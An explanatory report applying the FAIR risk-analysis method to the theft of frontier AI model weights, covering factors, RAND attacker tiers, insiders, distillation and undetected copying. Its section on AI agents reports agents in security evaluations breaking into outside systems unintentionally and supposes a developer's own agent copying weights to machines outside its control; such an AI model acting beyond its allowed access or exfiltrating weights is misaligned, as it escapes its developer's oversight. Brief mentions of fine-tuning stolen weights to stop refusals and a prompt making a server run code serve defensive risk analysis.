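# Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Applied to the Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights

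## What FAIR is and what model weights are

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating how much an organisation stands to lose when something goes wrong with its information, such as a theft, an outage or a mistake. The analyst splits the risk into factors: how often attackers try, how often they succeed, and how much a successful attack costs the organisation. The analyst estimates each factor as a range rather than a single figure, and a simulation turns the ranges into a forecast of financial losses. The Open Group, a consortium that writes technology standards, publishes one version of the method under the name Open FAIR. The FAIR Institute, a nonprofit first chaired by the method's inventor, publishes its own.

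The usual examples in the FAIR literature are lost laptops, leaked customer records and web servers under attack. The weights of a frontier AI model, one at the leading edge of capability, differ from these assets in ways that affect nearly every FAIR factor.

### Model weights and research secrets

A large AI model performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations on its input, and the result depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs large amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. When training ends, the weights are stored in ordinary files. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each (illustrative figures, since developers seldom publish theirs) takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

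Whoever copies those files and has enough computing power can run the model. The thief gets it for the cost of the break-in, without paying for the chips, electricity, researchers and failed attempts that went into developing it. A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, where it can log requests, refuse some of them and shut accounts. Someone who has the files avoids these controls and can train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

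Weight theft is also hard to notice and harder to undo. The thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so no file goes missing, and the developer cannot cancel the copy as a bank cancels a stolen card. However, the copy loses value as better models appear.

Research secrets are the methods and know-how behind a model, such as how the developer prepared its data, which training settings worked, and which plausible ideas failed. They are found in code, documents and people's heads. They help a thief build the next model, but only if the thief has the chips and engineers to use them. Weights give a thief one finished model and reveal fairly little about how the developer made it.

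### From a draft to a standard

Jack Jones, an information security executive, began developing FAIR in 2001 while at Nationwide Mutual Insurance, according to Kutler in *A VaR Standard for Cyber and Operational Risk*. The method was public by 2005, when Rasmussen, in *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR)*, pointed readers of a security mailing list to the eighteenth version of a draft introduction.

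One problem FAIR addressed was inconsistent vocabulary. Jones told Kutler that he had seen the heads of risk management, audit, security and compliance each define risk differently. One commonly cited formula defines risk as threat times vulnerability, divided by controls. The Open Group objects in its Risk Analysis standard that the formula does not specify whether "threat" means the force of an attack or the number of attacks, and that it omits the size of the loss.

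In June 2008, The Open Group's Security Forum began work on a common set of risk terms, starting from FAIR, according to Security Today's *Open Group Seeks Universal Risk Management Taxonomy* (2008). Risk Management Insight, where Jones was chief technology officer, contributed FAIR. The resulting Risk Taxonomy standard (O-RT), published in January 2009, defines the factors. The Risk Analysis standard (O-RA), published in October 2013, covers how to estimate and combine them. The Open Group revised both standards together in 2020, and its *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) describes that revision as a restructuring without substantial change to the content. Small corrections in November 2021 produced O-RT 3.0.1 and O-RA 2.0.1.

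The 2021 editions remain the working reference, although newer ones exist. *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program* (Linford and Brouch, 2025) announced O-RT 3.1 and O-RA 2.1 in May 2025. The new editions align the standards with version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, which had added a governance function. The only other changes mentioned are small edits for consistency, so the factors should be the same as in 2021. The Open Group's own list of Open FAIR standards still ended with the 2021 editions in March 2026, and those were still the most recent texts behind its analyst certification in May 2026.

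The FAIR Institute, which Jones launched in 2016, issued Version 3.0 of its model in January 2025. Its tree of factors is the same as The Open Group's, except that it uses "susceptibility" for what The Open Group calls vulnerability. More importantly, The Open Group requires analysts to value every loss in currency, while FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) also allows other measures, such as the probability that a mission fails. This matters for model weights because their theft could cause harm that is never a financial loss to the owner. Neither organisation wrote mainly for AI developers. FAIR Institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) lists trade secrets among the assets at risk, and nation-states and AI agents among the threats, but does not name model weights.

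### The tree of factors

The Open Group's O-RT standard defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". The loss is measured for the primary stakeholder, the party that owns or is accountable for the asset. The rest of the method breaks frequency and magnitude into smaller factors.

```
Risk
├── Loss event frequency (LEF)
│   ├── Threat event frequency (TEF)
│   │   ├── Contact frequency
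│   │   └── Probability of action
│   └── Vulnerability
│       ├── Threat capability (TCap)
│       └── Resistance strength (RS)
└── Loss magnitude (LM)
    ├── Primary loss magnitude
    └── Secondary loss
        ├── Secondary loss event frequency
        └── Secondary loss magnitude
```

| Factor | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss event frequency | How often an attacker causes harm to the asset | Events per year, or the probability of one event in a period |
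| Threat event frequency | How often an attacker acts against the asset, successfully or not | Same |
| Contact frequency | How often an attacker reaches the asset | Same |
| Probability of action | Chance that an attacker who has reached the asset then acts | 0 to 100% |
| Vulnerability | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0 to 100% |
| Threat capability | The attacker's rank in skill and resources | Percentile |
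| Resistance strength | The percentile of attackers that the controls can resist | Percentile |
| Loss magnitude | Total cost of one loss event | Money |
| Primary loss magnitude | Direct cost of the event | Money |
| Secondary loss event frequency | Chance that the event provokes costly reactions from outsiders such as customers or regulators | 0 to 100%, despite the name |
| Secondary loss magnitude | Cost of those reactions | Money |

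Four relations hold the tree together:

- LEF = TEF × vulnerability
- TEF = contact frequency × probability of action
- Vulnerability = the probability that TCap exceeds RS
- LM = primary loss + secondary loss

Vulnerability is the fraction of threat events that become loss events, so multiplying it by the number of threat events gives the number of loss events. Similarly, multiplying the number of contacts by the fraction that lead to attempts gives the number of attempts.

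In an example with invented numbers, attackers reach a developer's systems ten times a year and act 40% of the time, which makes four attempts a year. If 5% of attempts succeed, LEF is 0.2 losses a year, or one every five years. If each loss costs $10 million directly and has a 50% chance of causing $80 million of secondary loss, the average loss magnitude is 10 + 0.5 × 80 = $50 million. The average annual loss is then 0.2 × 50 = $10 million.

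Simple multiplication can mislead when an event can happen only once, as with the first theft of a given model's weights. For such events, The Open Group has analysts state LEF as a probability within a period. Four attempts a year with a 5% chance each give a probability of 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of at least one success, close to the 0.2 from multiplication. At a vulnerability of 50%, multiplication gives two thefts a year, while the probability of a first theft is about 94%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, in line with The Open Group's general assumption that the factors are independent. Attackers who study the defence make that assumption less reliable.

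### Percentiles, ranges and simulation

Threat capability and resistance strength have no natural unit, so FAIR expresses both as percentiles in a ranking of attackers. An attacker at the 90th percentile is more capable than 90% of attackers, and controls with a resistance strength at the 80th percentile should stop the weakest 80%. Both measures depend on which attackers are ranked, and the FAIR texts differ on whether the ranking covers all attackers or one group of them.

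For every factor, the analyst estimates a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, and chooses a distribution that fits what he or she knows. The range should have a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. The Open Group recommends a test from Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement. The analyst imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the range contains the true value and spinning a wheel that gives a 90% chance of winning $1,000. An analyst who prefers the wheel should widen the range.

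Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges. A computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible annual losses. The analyst can then read off the average loss, or the loss that only one simulated year in ten exceeds. The same technique estimates vulnerability when nobody has counted successes and failures. The computer repeatedly draws a capability and a resistance, and vulnerability is the share of draws in which capability is higher.

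### How far down the tree to go

The Open Group's O-RA advises analysts to estimate at the highest level of the FAIR tree that their data support, and to go down a level only when the higher estimate is too vague to settle the decision and better information exists below. The aim is the simplest model that is accurate and precise enough to use. Working lower down takes more time and often means estimating more abstract quantities without improving the answer.

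Decomposition helps when the parts are better known than the whole. In The Open Group's example, someone who knows Shakespeare's work well can estimate directly that he wrote between 20 and 40 plays. Someone who knows only the period can guess that he had 10 to 30 productive years and wrote one to three plays a year, for a total of 10 to 90. The second range is much wider, but it reflects what that person knows, and research on either part will narrow it.

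An analyst estimates LEF directly when the organisation has a recent record of the same kind of loss. Without such a record, or if the controls have changed since, the analyst estimates TEF and vulnerability instead. The purpose of the analysis can also require lower-level estimates. To compare two security measures that would make a break-in harder, the analyst has to estimate how each changes resistance strength, because higher-level estimates would not show the effect.

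A developer that has never detected a theft of its weights has no loss record. The Open Group treats the absence of events as some data, though it is weak data where a theft can go unnoticed. The developer probably has logs of phishing messages and intrusion attempts, which support some estimate of TEF. It has very little data on vulnerability, and the next level down offers only percentile ranks, which are harder to check than anything above them. An analyst of weights theft who follows the rule therefore moves towards the part of the tree with the least evidence.

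### Four kinds of control

O-RA has five stages: scoping the scenario, estimating frequency, estimating magnitude, deriving the risk, and modeling what security measures would change. The Open Group sorts controls by the factor they act on. The examples for weights in the last column are illustrations.

| Kind of control | Factor it changes | Examples in O-RA | Example for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
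| Avoidance | Contact frequency | Firewall filters, fewer people with access | Fewer copies of the weights, on fewer machines |
| Deterrent | Probability of action | Policies, logging, enforcement | Monitoring of access that staff know about |
| Vulnerability | Vulnerability, usually by raising resistance strength | Authentication, patching | Encryption of the weights everywhere except inside the chips that run the model |
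| Responsive | Loss magnitude | Backups, incident response | Legal action against a company that uses a stolen copy |

Deterrent controls work only on attackers who know about them, because they change the attacker's estimate of gain, effort and danger. Responsive controls help least against weight theft. Backups restore lost data and credit monitoring limits the harm to customers, but neither gets the stolen copy of the weights back.

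Detection has no row in the table because The Open Group counts it under whichever factor it affects. Logging can deter attackers, let defenders step in before a loss occurs, and shorten the response afterwards. For weights, stepping in before the loss looks the most valuable. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer over a connection of 100 megabits per second, so an alarm that lets defenders stop the transfer halfway can prevent the loss.

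O-RA also provides two labels for results where a low LEF can be misleading. An analyst marks a result "fragile" when attempts are frequent and a single preventive control keeps losses down, and "unstable" when losses are rare only because attempts are rare. A developer with weak protection that has avoided theft only because no capable attacker has yet tried to take its weights would get the "unstable" label, however low its LEF.

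## Defining the asset, the attacker and the loss event

A FAIR estimate covers one kind of loss, to one party, caused by one group of attackers. "How likely is it that someone steals our AI?" is too vague to estimate, because the answer depends on which model, which thieves and what counts as stealing. The Open Group therefore makes scoping the first of O-RA's five stages. It argues that careful scoping shortens an analysis, because the analyst knows what data to look for and has less to revise. Scoping produces a one-sentence loss scenario with five elements.

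| Element | Meaning in Open FAIR | For stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Primary stakeholder | The party that owns or is accountable for the asset and bears the loss | The AI developer |
| Asset | Information or a system that loses value, or creates liability, when an attacker breaches it | The complete weights of one named model |
| Threat community | Attackers who share key traits | A criminal group with no inside access |
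| Threat event | An act against the asset, successful or not | An attempt to reach and copy the weights |
| Loss event | A successful act that causes a loss the stakeholder can observe | A complete copy reaches machines outside the developer's control |

Put together, the elements give this scenario:

> A criminal group with no inside access copies the complete weights of Model A from the developer's servers to machines it controls. The developer pays to investigate and contain the theft, and may lose more if customers, competitors or regulators react.

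The definition includes the word "complete" because part of a model's weights is generally of little use on its own. A transfer that defenders stop halfway therefore counts only as a threat event. The phrase "machines it controls" excludes cases where an intruder reaches the weights on the developer's servers but gets no further.

The developer is the primary stakeholder even when a cloud company hosts the weights. The cloud company could analyse the same theft and get a very different loss estimate, since it stands to lose a customer and perhaps a lawsuit. Open FAIR treats governments and the public as secondary stakeholders, so harm to them enters the estimate only if they respond in ways that cost the developer money.

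### What counts as the asset

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, is the fullest public study of weights theft. RAND concentrates on weights because they combine everything that went into training, including computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure of the calculations that use the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect because it contains much less information and more staff need to know it, and a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. An analyst can therefore leave the theft of the architecture out of the scenario.

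A developer usually keeps several copies of the same weights, for instance on training machines, on customer-facing servers and in backups. The asset is the information, so copying any one of them causes the same loss. But some copies may be much less protected than others, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways into an organisation. If the backups have much weaker controls than the main servers, they need their own scenario. Weights that the developer has already published don't need a scenario, because protecting a copy of them no longer has any value.

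The Open Group also advises against mixing types of asset. In its example, a thief takes a laptop from an employee's car, and the analyst estimates the loss of the hardware and the loss of the data separately. A break-in that yields both weights and research secrets likewise calls for two analyses. The two assets leak in different ways. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, while research secrets can escape in a conversation.

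### RAND's five tiers of attacker

Open FAIR has no standard list of attackers. The Open Group suggests that each organisation write profiles of its own threat communities, covering traits such as motive, skill, resources, sponsorship, access method and tolerance for personal risk, and reuse them across analyses. For weights theft, RAND's five tiers of operational capacity (OC) supply much of the profile. RAND developed the tiers in consultation with experts, and its 32 interviewees included national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies.

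| Tier | RAND's title | Resources of the operation, at most roughly |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills, several days and $1,000, with no existing attack infrastructure or access |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One such person, several weeks and $10,000, with personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months and $1 million, with either major attack infrastructure or existing access to the organisation |
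| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year and $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years and $1 billion, with state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

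The tiers classify operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. An intelligence agency that spends a modest sum on an AI developer as one target among many is running an OC4 operation. If its government makes the developer a top priority, the agency's operation becomes OC5. Each tier includes all the abilities of the tiers below it. RAND treats the boundaries between tiers as thresholds on a continuum, and where a tier's title and description conflict, the description applies. RAND also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to protect weights against the tier with the same number.

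RAND's scale covers funding, expertise, workforce, infrastructure and access, but not motive. An analyst using the tiers in FAIR has to add motive to estimate how often an attacker will try and what the attacker will do with a copy. A criminal group that wants a ransom and a company that wants a cheaper product may both belong to OC3, but they would cause different losses.

### One scenario for each kind of attacker

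The Open Group allows one analysis to cover several threat communities, but advises separate scenarios when they differ significantly in capability, route of attack or how often they act. Attackers seeking model weights differ in all three. The largest budget in RAND's attacker tiers is a million times the smallest. RAND describes the best-resourced state operations as infrequent even for the most advanced states, while amateurs and opportunists can try constantly.

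Pooling weak and strong attackers can distort a forecast, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose weak attackers make 50 attempts a year, of which 0.1% succeed, and a strong attacker makes one attempt every ten years with a 60% chance of success. The weak attackers cause 0.05 thefts a year and the strong one causes 0.06, for a total of 0.11. Pooled, this is 50.1 attempts a year with a vulnerability of about 0.22%. Suppose the developer then buys a phishing filter that stops half of the weak attackers' successes but does nothing against the strong one. The true total falls to 0.085 thefts a year. An analyst with only the pooled figures would probably halve the vulnerability and forecast 0.055, overstating the filter's benefit by more than a factor of two.

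A workable division for weights theft would be:

| Scenario | RAND tier | Reason for a separate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic outsiders | OC1 and OC2 | Many attempts, little skill |
| Criminal groups and industrial spies | OC3 | Skilled, but must break in from outside |
| Insiders acting for themselves | OC3 | Already have access |
| State operations at ordinary priority | OC4 | Well resourced, with many other targets |
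| State operations at top priority | OC5 | Very rare and very capable |
| The developer's own AI agents | None | Already have access, with no human attacker behind them |

Not every developer needs to consider all six communities. The Open Group tells analysts to select the probable ones and leave out those that are only possible, so a small company with an unremarkable model could drop the OC5 scenario and record why.

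### Insiders

RAND places disgruntled employees in the same tier, OC3, as criminal hackers and terrorists, and acknowledges that the tier is especially diverse. This mixture is a problem for FAIR. An employee who works on the model has frequent contact with the weights, but the chance that any one contact leads to theft is tiny. An outside group rarely reaches the weights, but has usually decided to act before it does. RAND also rates the feasibility of each type of attack for OC3 by whichever member of the tier is best at it. An analyst who applied all the ratings to one OC3 attacker would be describing someone with a top hacker's tools and a trusted employee's access, and few real attackers have both.

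The insider scenario should include only people who act on their own account. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, but in those cases another attacker is using the insider. If a state pays an engineer to copy the files, the theft belongs in the state's scenario, and counting it under insiders as well would inflate the total. An employee who takes the weights and then looks for a buyer is harder to classify. It seems best to go by who started the attempt, which would make this an insider theft.

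Experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed considerably about several other types of attack. Their agreement is a reason to include an insider scenario in almost any analysis, though it does not establish how frequent insider attacks are.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by writing and running code. The Open Group's O-RT allows for non-human attackers. Its explanation of the probability of action includes "artificially intelligent" threat agents among those that may or may not act once they reach an asset. Its example is a malicious program, which O-RT calls an extension of its human creators.

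An AI agent that a criminal or a state uses to break in is part of its operator's resources. The analyst therefore keeps it in the operator's scenario and raises the estimates of how often that threat community attempts the theft or how capable the community is.

The description fits less well when the developer runs the agent. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents in security evaluations had broken into the systems of outside organisations without their operators intending it. If an agent took weights in this way, no human would have intended the theft, and the agent's nearest human creator, the developer, would be the victim.

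Open FAIR sorts threat events into malicious acts, errors, failures and natural events. A developer's AI agent that copies weights against its instructions could count as a failure, since The Open Group uses that term for a correct command that a system does not carry out as intended. It could also count as malicious if the agent was pursuing the copy as a goal. Giving these agents their own scenario matters more than choosing the category, because two of FAIR's usual assumptions are doubtful for them. The first is that attackers can be deterred, but The Open Group notes that non-human attackers may not respond to deterrence. The second is that attempts are independent, which the standard calculation assumes. This would be a serious mistake if a developer ran thousands of agents on the same model, and a flaw that led one to attempt a theft led many others to do so at about the same time.

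The definition of the loss event needs only a small change. An agent might copy the weights to rented machines that no outsider controls, so the scenario should require that the weights reach machines outside the developer's control, but not that a particular person possesses them.

### Copying weights and distilling a model

A rival can also gain from a closed model without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the closed model's outputs. This is called distillation. Just Security calls the technique well established and often legitimate, and says the "student" model learns to replicate the "teacher" at lower cost than training from scratch. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

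In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) from US models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware. The companies allegedly sent their requests through ordinary programming interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, and through a grey market of proxies that hid where the requests came from.

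These are accusations, and some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. The practice also occurs outside China. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

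RAND includes distillation among its 38 ways to attack model weights because its study covers mimicry as well as copying. In a FAIR analysis, distillation should have its own scenario. The distiller never touches the weights, so encrypting them or limiting who can reach them has no effect. Against distillation, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend detecting abnormal accounts, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing information between companies. The result also differs from theft, because the distiller gets a model that imitates some of the original's abilities rather than the original itself.

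A loss event has to be something an analyst can count. A campaign may involve millions of requests, most of them indistinguishable from normal use, so it makes sense to count campaigns rather than requests. If the agencies are right, large US developers have faced several campaigns in about two years, which is far more often than weights theft could plausibly occur. Averaging the two would overstate the frequency of theft and understate the loss from each one.

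Model extraction is a third method, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from the model's answers. If it produces a usable copy, it belongs in the same category as copying, although the attacker queries the model as a distiller does.

### A theft that nobody notices

If an attacker copies the weights and the developer never finds out, Open FAIR classifies the theft as a threat event, the same category as a failed break-in. The Open Group counts a loss as a loss event only once someone detects it, reasoning that an organisation must observe a loss before it can respond to it or value it.

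For many incidents this is reasonable. An intruder who has entered a network and done nothing there has not yet caused the owner a loss, and the owner pays investigators and lawyers only after discovering the intrusion. Copying is different because some of the harm occurs whether or not the victim knows about the theft. A competitor with stolen weights can offer a cheaper service, and the developer loses customers without learning why. The Open Group expects that victims will probably recognise this type of damage eventually, if late. That may be true when the thief is a commercial rival, but a state could run a stolen model inside its own agencies without leaving any public trace.

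O-RT is not entirely consistent on the point. Its glossary defines a loss event as a successful breach or impairment of an asset and does not mention detection. Elsewhere, The Open Group writes that a stolen trade secret is "lost immediately", even though the effects take a long time to appear.

The annual number of loss events depends considerably on whether undetected thefts count. In an illustrative case, attackers make four attempts a year and 5% succeed, for 0.2 thefts a year. If only detected thefts count, the frequency is 0.05 a year when the developer discovers 25% of thefts, and rises to 0.15 when better monitoring increases that share to 75%.

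| | 25% discovered | 75% discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 4 | 4 |
| Actual thefts per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LEF if only discovered thefts count | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Vulnerability if only discovered thefts count | 1.25% | 3.75% |
| LEF if every theft counts | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Vulnerability if every theft counts | 5% | 5% |

Under the rule, better monitoring triples LEF even though attackers steal the weights as often as before, so a developer could lower its estimated risk by switching the monitoring off. The rule also lets the two ways of estimating vulnerability give different results. One is the probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength, which depends only on the attackers and the controls they have to overcome, so it stays at 5% in both columns. The other is the observed fraction of attempts that become loss events, which changes with the quality of the monitoring.

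The solution is to define the loss event as the copying of the weights, which occurs when a complete set reaches machines outside the developer's control, whether or not anyone notices. This definition agrees with O-RT's glossary but departs from the rule on detection, so the analyst should record it among the documented assumptions that O-RA requires. Discovery then affects loss magnitude. A discovered theft brings costs from the investigation and from the reactions of customers and regulators, though early discovery may also limit what the thief can do. Monitoring that stops a copy before it is complete still lowers LEF because it prevents the event.

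The FAIR Institute's text has no rule that classifies an undetected loss as a threat event, so an analyst who follows that version can count the copying as the loss without making an exception. For weights theft, the two versions could therefore give LEFs that differ by a factor of four, as in the first column of the table.

Counting every theft, discovered or not, means that the developer cannot check the estimated frequency against its own records. At 0.2 thefts a year, with 25% discovered, a developer has about an 86% chance of discovering no theft in three years, but only about a 55% chance that none has happened. If these inputs are right, a developer with a clean three-year record still faces a 36% chance that someone has copied its weights unnoticed. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it becomes stronger as monitoring improves.

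Public cases have the same bias. RAND counted one definite leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Those leaks were easy to notice because copies were circulating online. A thief who wants to use a model secretly has good reason not to publish it. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An analyst who estimated theft from known cases alone would probably overestimate how common leakers are relative to spies.

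### One theft per model

An attacker who has a complete copy of a model's weights has no need to steal them again, so the analyst states LEF as a probability, following The Open Group's rule for one-time events. When the analyst starts from a yearly rate, the conversion is:

Probability of at least one theft = 1 − e^(−rate × years)

The formula follows from dividing the period into n short intervals, each with the same small chance of a theft, rate × years / n. The chance of no theft in any interval is (1 − rate × years / n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rate × years) as n grows. Subtracting this limit from 1 gives the chance of at least one theft.

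| Period | Rate × years | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2 | 18% |
| 3 years | 0.6 | 45% |
| 5 years | 1.0 | 63% |

Simply multiplying the rate by the number of years would give 60% for three years and certainty for five.

The formula gives slightly lower probabilities than the calculation with exactly four attempts a year, which gave 18.5%, because it allows the number of attempts to vary, and some years have fewer than four. The gap grows with vulnerability. If half of all attempts succeed, the chance of theft in a year is 94% with four fixed attempts and 86% with the formula. The formula suits most attackers on weights better, since nobody knows in advance how many attempts they will make in a year.

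The Poisson formula assumes that thefts are independent of each other, but the rate need not be constant. If an analyst expects 0.3 thefts in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third as the model ages, the rates add up to 0.6 and the three-year probability of theft is 45%, the same as with a constant rate of 0.2 a year. Rates for separate scenarios can also be added. Rates of 0.13 for states, 0.05 for criminals and 0.02 for insiders add up to 0.2, which gives an 18% chance that at least one of them steals the weights within a year. Adding the three separate probabilities would give 19%, because it double-counts years in which two threat communities succeed.

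Each thief can steal a given model only once, but two threat communities can steal the same model. The second theft may cause the larger loss, for instance if a state copies the weights quietly and a criminal group later posts them online. An analyst can capture this by keeping a separate scenario for each community, with its own first theft and its own loss.

Each new model is a new asset, and its risk period starts when its weights first exist, which may be weeks or months before release. If a model stays valuable for 18 months, a rate of 0.2 a year gives a 26% chance that someone steals it in that time. A developer that releases two such models a year would have six in three years, and at 26% each it should expect about 1.6 thefts among them. This assumes that 0.2 is the rate for each model. If it is instead the rate at which attackers break into the developer's systems and take weights,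 the developer should expect 0.6 break-ins over three years, and attackers could take every model on the same servers in one break-in. The scenario therefore has to state whether the rate applies to a model or to the developer.

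## Threat event frequency, or how often attackers try

Threat event frequency (TEF) is the product of contact frequency and the probability of action. To estimate it for model weights, an analyst first has to decide where contact begins and how much activity counts as one attempt.

### Contact with the weights

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines contact as an attacker establishing a physical or network connection to the asset, and distinguishes three kinds. Random contact happens when an attacker stumbles on the asset during undirected activity. Regular contact is part of someone's routine, as when cleaners pass the same desk every evening. Intentional contact happens when an attacker seeks out a particular target. All three can occur wherever a developer holds or uses weights.

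| Place | Random contact | Regular contact | Intentional contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, including backups | An automated scan finds a folder open to the internet | Administrators maintain the storage system | An intruder with a stolen password searches for the weight files |
| Training clusters | A training job installs a software package that criminals have infected | Engineers load and save the weights | An attacker plants code in machine learning software that the developer uses |
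| Inference servers, which run the model for customers | A scan for outdated software reaches a server | Engineers install new versions of the model | An attacker sends a prompt designed to make the server run code |
| Cloud providers | Criminals break in looking for any customer's data | Technicians service the machines | A state breaks in to reach the developer |
| Staff with access | A mass phishing message reaches an engineer | Staff work with the weights | An attacker bribes or threatens an engineer, or gets its own candidate hired |

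Random contact by one group can lead to intentional contact by another. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) describes a criminal group, UNC6780, that spread malware through public software libraries, collected login details for AI tools and sold them to other criminals. A buyer targeting a particular developer could start from a login collected by chance, though that login would not necessarily give access to model weights.

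Ordinary customer requests should not count as contact in a copying scenario. The server uses the weights to answer each request, but the customer receives only the output. Counting requests would push contact frequency into the billions and the probability of action towards zero, and nobody can estimate either with confidence.

An analyst could define contact narrowly, as an attacker reaching a machine that holds the weights, or widely, as an attacker reaching any system, account or person that could lead there. Suppose outsiders start ten campaigns a year, one reaches the weights, and attackers who get that far succeed half the time. The narrow definition gives one attempt a year with a vulnerability of 50%, and the wide definition gives ten with a vulnerability of 5%, so both give 0.5 thefts a year. But a firewall that keeps intruders away from the weights lowers contact frequency under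 the narrow definition and vulnerability under the wide one, so an analyst who switches between them could count the firewall's benefit twice. The wide definition fits a scenario whose threat event is an attempt to reach and copy the weights.

Splitting TEF into contact frequency and probability of action works best for insiders. Suppose 200 employees can reach the weights on 250 working days a year, for 50,000 contacts a year. If one contact in 500,000 leads to an attempted theft, TEF is 0.1 a year. Odds of one in 500,000 are hard to estimate, so it is easier to ask how many employees in 2,000 would attempt a theft in a given year. One in 2,000 gives the same TEF of 0.1. Cutting access to 50 people would reduce it to 0.025, provided they are no more likely to steal than the employees who lost access.

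Outsiders have usually decided to act before they make contact, so their probability of action is close to one and adds little to the estimate. It is more useful to estimate threat event frequency (TEF) directly, as the number of campaigns they start.

### What one attempt is

An intelligence service might spend eight months trying to steal one AI developer's model weights by sending phishing messages, scanning servers and testing stolen passwords. An analyst can count this as one campaign or as a thousand separate probes. That choice determines whether vulnerability means the chance that the whole campaign ends with a complete copy of the weights or the chance that a single probe leads to one.

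| Illustrative figures | One campaign | A thousand probes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 1,000 |
| Vulnerability | 30% | 0.03% |
| Expected number of successes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of at least one success | 30% | 26% |
| Chance of two or more successes | 0% | 3.7% |

The 26% is 1 − 0.9997¹⁰⁰⁰. It is lower than 30% because some of the expected successes fall in years when more than one probe succeeds. To match a campaign with a 30% chance of success, each probe would need a success rate of about 0.0357%.

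Probes are also unlikely to be independent when one team sends them all at one target. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer has a flaw the team will eventually find, and that without the flaw every probe fails. The chance of theft is then 30% whether the team sends a thousand probes or ten thousand.

Mixing the two units causes a much larger error than the difference between 30% and 26%. An analyst might take the thousand attempts from the developer's security logs and the 30% from an expert who had a whole campaign in mind, then multiply them to get 300 thefts a year. Multiplying one campaign by 0.03% would instead understate the risk a thousandfold.

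For skilled outsiders, the campaign is the better unit because it is something an expert can judge and because it matches RAND's feasibility scores, which rate how likely a single operation is to be able to carry out a given type of attack. However, the scores already include the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and danger. An analyst who derives vulnerability from them and also multiplies by a probability of action may count some of the attacker's reluctance twice. The scores are also not probabilities of theft, because RAND counts a step that only brings the attacker closer to the weights as a success.

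One workable rule is that a campaign starts with the attacker's first step towards a developer's weights and ends when the attacker succeeds, gives up or loses all access. If the attacker later returns by a new route, that is a new campaign. For an insider, one attempt is one person's decision to take the weights, however many files that person opens.

Campaigns can outlast the period of the analysis. RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network, go undiscovered for years. Suppose states start one campaign against a developer every two years and each lasts two years. A model that stays valuable for 18 months after training would then face 1.75 campaigns on average, of which 0.75 would be new and one would already be under way when training finished. An analyst who counts only new campaigns would miss more than half. Some campaigns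 would overlap only briefly with the 18 months, though, which leaves those attackers less time to succeed.

The 30% in the table also holds only if there is exactly one campaign. If the number of campaigns varies around an average of one a year, following the Poisson distribution that The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)* mentions for TEF, the chance of theft is 1 − e^(−0.3), again about 26%.

### What makes an attacker act

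The Open Group names three drivers of action: the value the attacker expects, the effort, and the risk of being caught and punished. All three depend on what the attacker believes, which may be wrong. The standard treats the decision as a weighing of costs and benefits without giving a formula, but one simple version is:

Expected gain = chance of success × value − cost of effort − chance of being caught × cost of punishment

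The figures below are invented to show how the drivers interact.

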